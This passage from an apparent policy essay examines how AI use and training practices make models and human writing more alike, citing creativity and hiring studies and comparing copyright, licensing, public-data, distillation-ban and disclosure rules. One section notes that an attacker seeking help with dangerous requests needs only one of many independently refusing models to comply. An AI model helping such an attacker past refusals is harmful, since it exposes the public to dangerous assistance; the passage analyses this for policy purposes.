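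D(x) = (1 − x)²·D_H + x²·D_A + 2x(1 − x)·D_HA

Here D_H is the average difference between two answers written without AI, D_A between two written with it, and D_HA between one written with AI and one without. With invented values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.65, variety rises slightly to 0.61 when 20% of people use the model, then falls to 0.40 when everyone does. A few users can therefore add variety if their answers differ from everyone else's.

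The loss was usually smaller when the team replaced the single model with five models playing various personas. Four of the five came from Chinese developers that US agencies accuse of distillation, and the fifth came from OpenAI. This suggests that using several models together can add some variety even when they have an alleged common ancestry, though the personas may account for much of that variety.

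The effect also depends on what people use a model for. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. When a model supplied the ideas, the metaphors became more alike. When people thought of their own metaphors and the model only polished the explanations, the ideas stayed about as varied as without AI, but their expression became more uniform. Independent raters rated individual writers as more creative when AI supplied the ideas, so each writer, like each of the hiring firms, had a reason to adopt the method that reduced variety for the group.

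These habits could feed back into training data. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals. If so, even text that people wrote themselves may give later models less variety. The effect may go beyond style, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI use can change the conclusions scientists draw.

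*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that artists who used image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. Midjourney, which is closed, mostly helped a small group, while the openly released Stable Diffusion brought in a wider range of contributors.

### When likeness helps

Correlated behavior is sometimes better, because a person who wants help with a dangerous request needs only one model to comply. Suppose ten models each refuse 90 percent of such requests. If they refuse independently, at least one will help with about 65 percent of the requests. If they all refuse the same ones, that falls to 10 percent. The variety that helps a company find faults also helps an attacker find a weak safeguard. RefusalBench suggests that models differ a good deal on dangerous biology requests, where similar refusals would be most useful.

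Similarity can also make models more predictable. A regulator who finds a flaw in one model would know to look for it in similar ones, and developers could share the fix. An attacker could reuse the flaw just as easily, so the benefit depends on who finds the flaw first. Bommasani and colleagues point out that sharing data and models spreads the cost of building them, and that an improvement to a shared model helps everyone who uses it. Distillation gives smaller developers access to abilities they couldn't afford to create.

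Accuracy can matter more than variety. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random mix. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model, because favored applicants received several offers and could choose. These results complicate the case for any rule that aims only to make models different.

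### Five rules and whom they shut out

Nobody seems to have measured how copyright or distillation rules affect how similar models are, so the effects in this table are inferences from the evidence on training and shared errors.

| Rule | Likely effect on variety among models | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fair use | Small increase | Authors, from payment and control |
| Compulsory or collective licensing | Depends mostly on the fees | Small developers if fees are flat; authors who want to refuse, if licensing is compulsory |
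| Publicly funded human text | Moderate increase if it includes varied answers and ratings | Communities whose writing the collection omits |
| Enforced distillation bans | Uncertain, possibly a decrease | Small and foreign developers |
| Disclosure of synthetic sources | Little at first, more if buyers use the information | Developers who can't trace their data |

Broad fair use would make it legally easier to train on human text, which would weaken one reason to replace it with model outputs. But US courts have mostly allowed unlicensed training so far, and American models already share many mistakes, so easier legal access to human text evidently isn't enough to keep models different. Broad fair use also wouldn't give developers access to websites that block them or cancel the terms of service that forbid distillation.

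Under compulsory licensing, any developer may use a work for a set fee, and the owner can't refuse. Under collective licensing, a body such as GEMA sells rights to many works at once. Either would save a startup from negotiating with thousands of publishers, but a flat fee would burden small developers far more than large ones. A flat $50 million is half a percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and ten times the revenue of a startup that earns $5 million. A fee of 1 percent of revenue would cost the startup $50,000. If a flat fee led small developers to train on free model outputs instead, licensing would cause the substitution that the copyright hypothesis predicts.

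Licensing one catalogue to every developer could also make training data more alike. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with shared records suggest this, though they used much smaller models. The effect would probably be small, because developers already crawl much of the same web. Exclusive deals would give each company different text but shut out anyone who couldn't outbid the largest developers.

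Public money could fund human-written text that anyone may use, including material from languages and communities that commercial collections neglect. Developers have already trained models on open text, so this is technically feasible, at least below the frontier. A collection of books alone would not change supervised fine-tuning, where the largest measured narrowing happens, so paying many different people to write and rate answers would probably do more for variety. The organizers would also have to keep out AI-written submissions, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues ran into.

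An enforced ban on distillation, such as the one H.R. 8283 would impose on foreign companies, would stop some developers from training their models to copy closed ones. Its effect depends on what those developers do next. They might write their own data, which would add variety. They might also all switch to the same few open models, or leave the market.

A ban that removed small open models would reduce variety, but wouldn't necessarily make the checks done by the remaining models less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were much less accurate, and the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, a little less often than GPT, Claude and Grok on their own.

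Disclosure would let a hospital avoid a second model trained by the same teacher as its first, and let researchers compare pairs of models with and without a shared teacher, though it wouldn't stop anyone from using a rival's outputs. The company name on a model is a poor substitute for disclosure, as the fact-checking study shows. Buyers could also test for shared errors directly, and Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track these errors.

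A small developer may not know which models generated the text in a public dataset it downloaded, and a truthful report could expose it to a lawsuit. Requiring developers to name only the sources they know, and protecting them when they make honest mistakes, would make disclosure less complete but shut out fewer developers.
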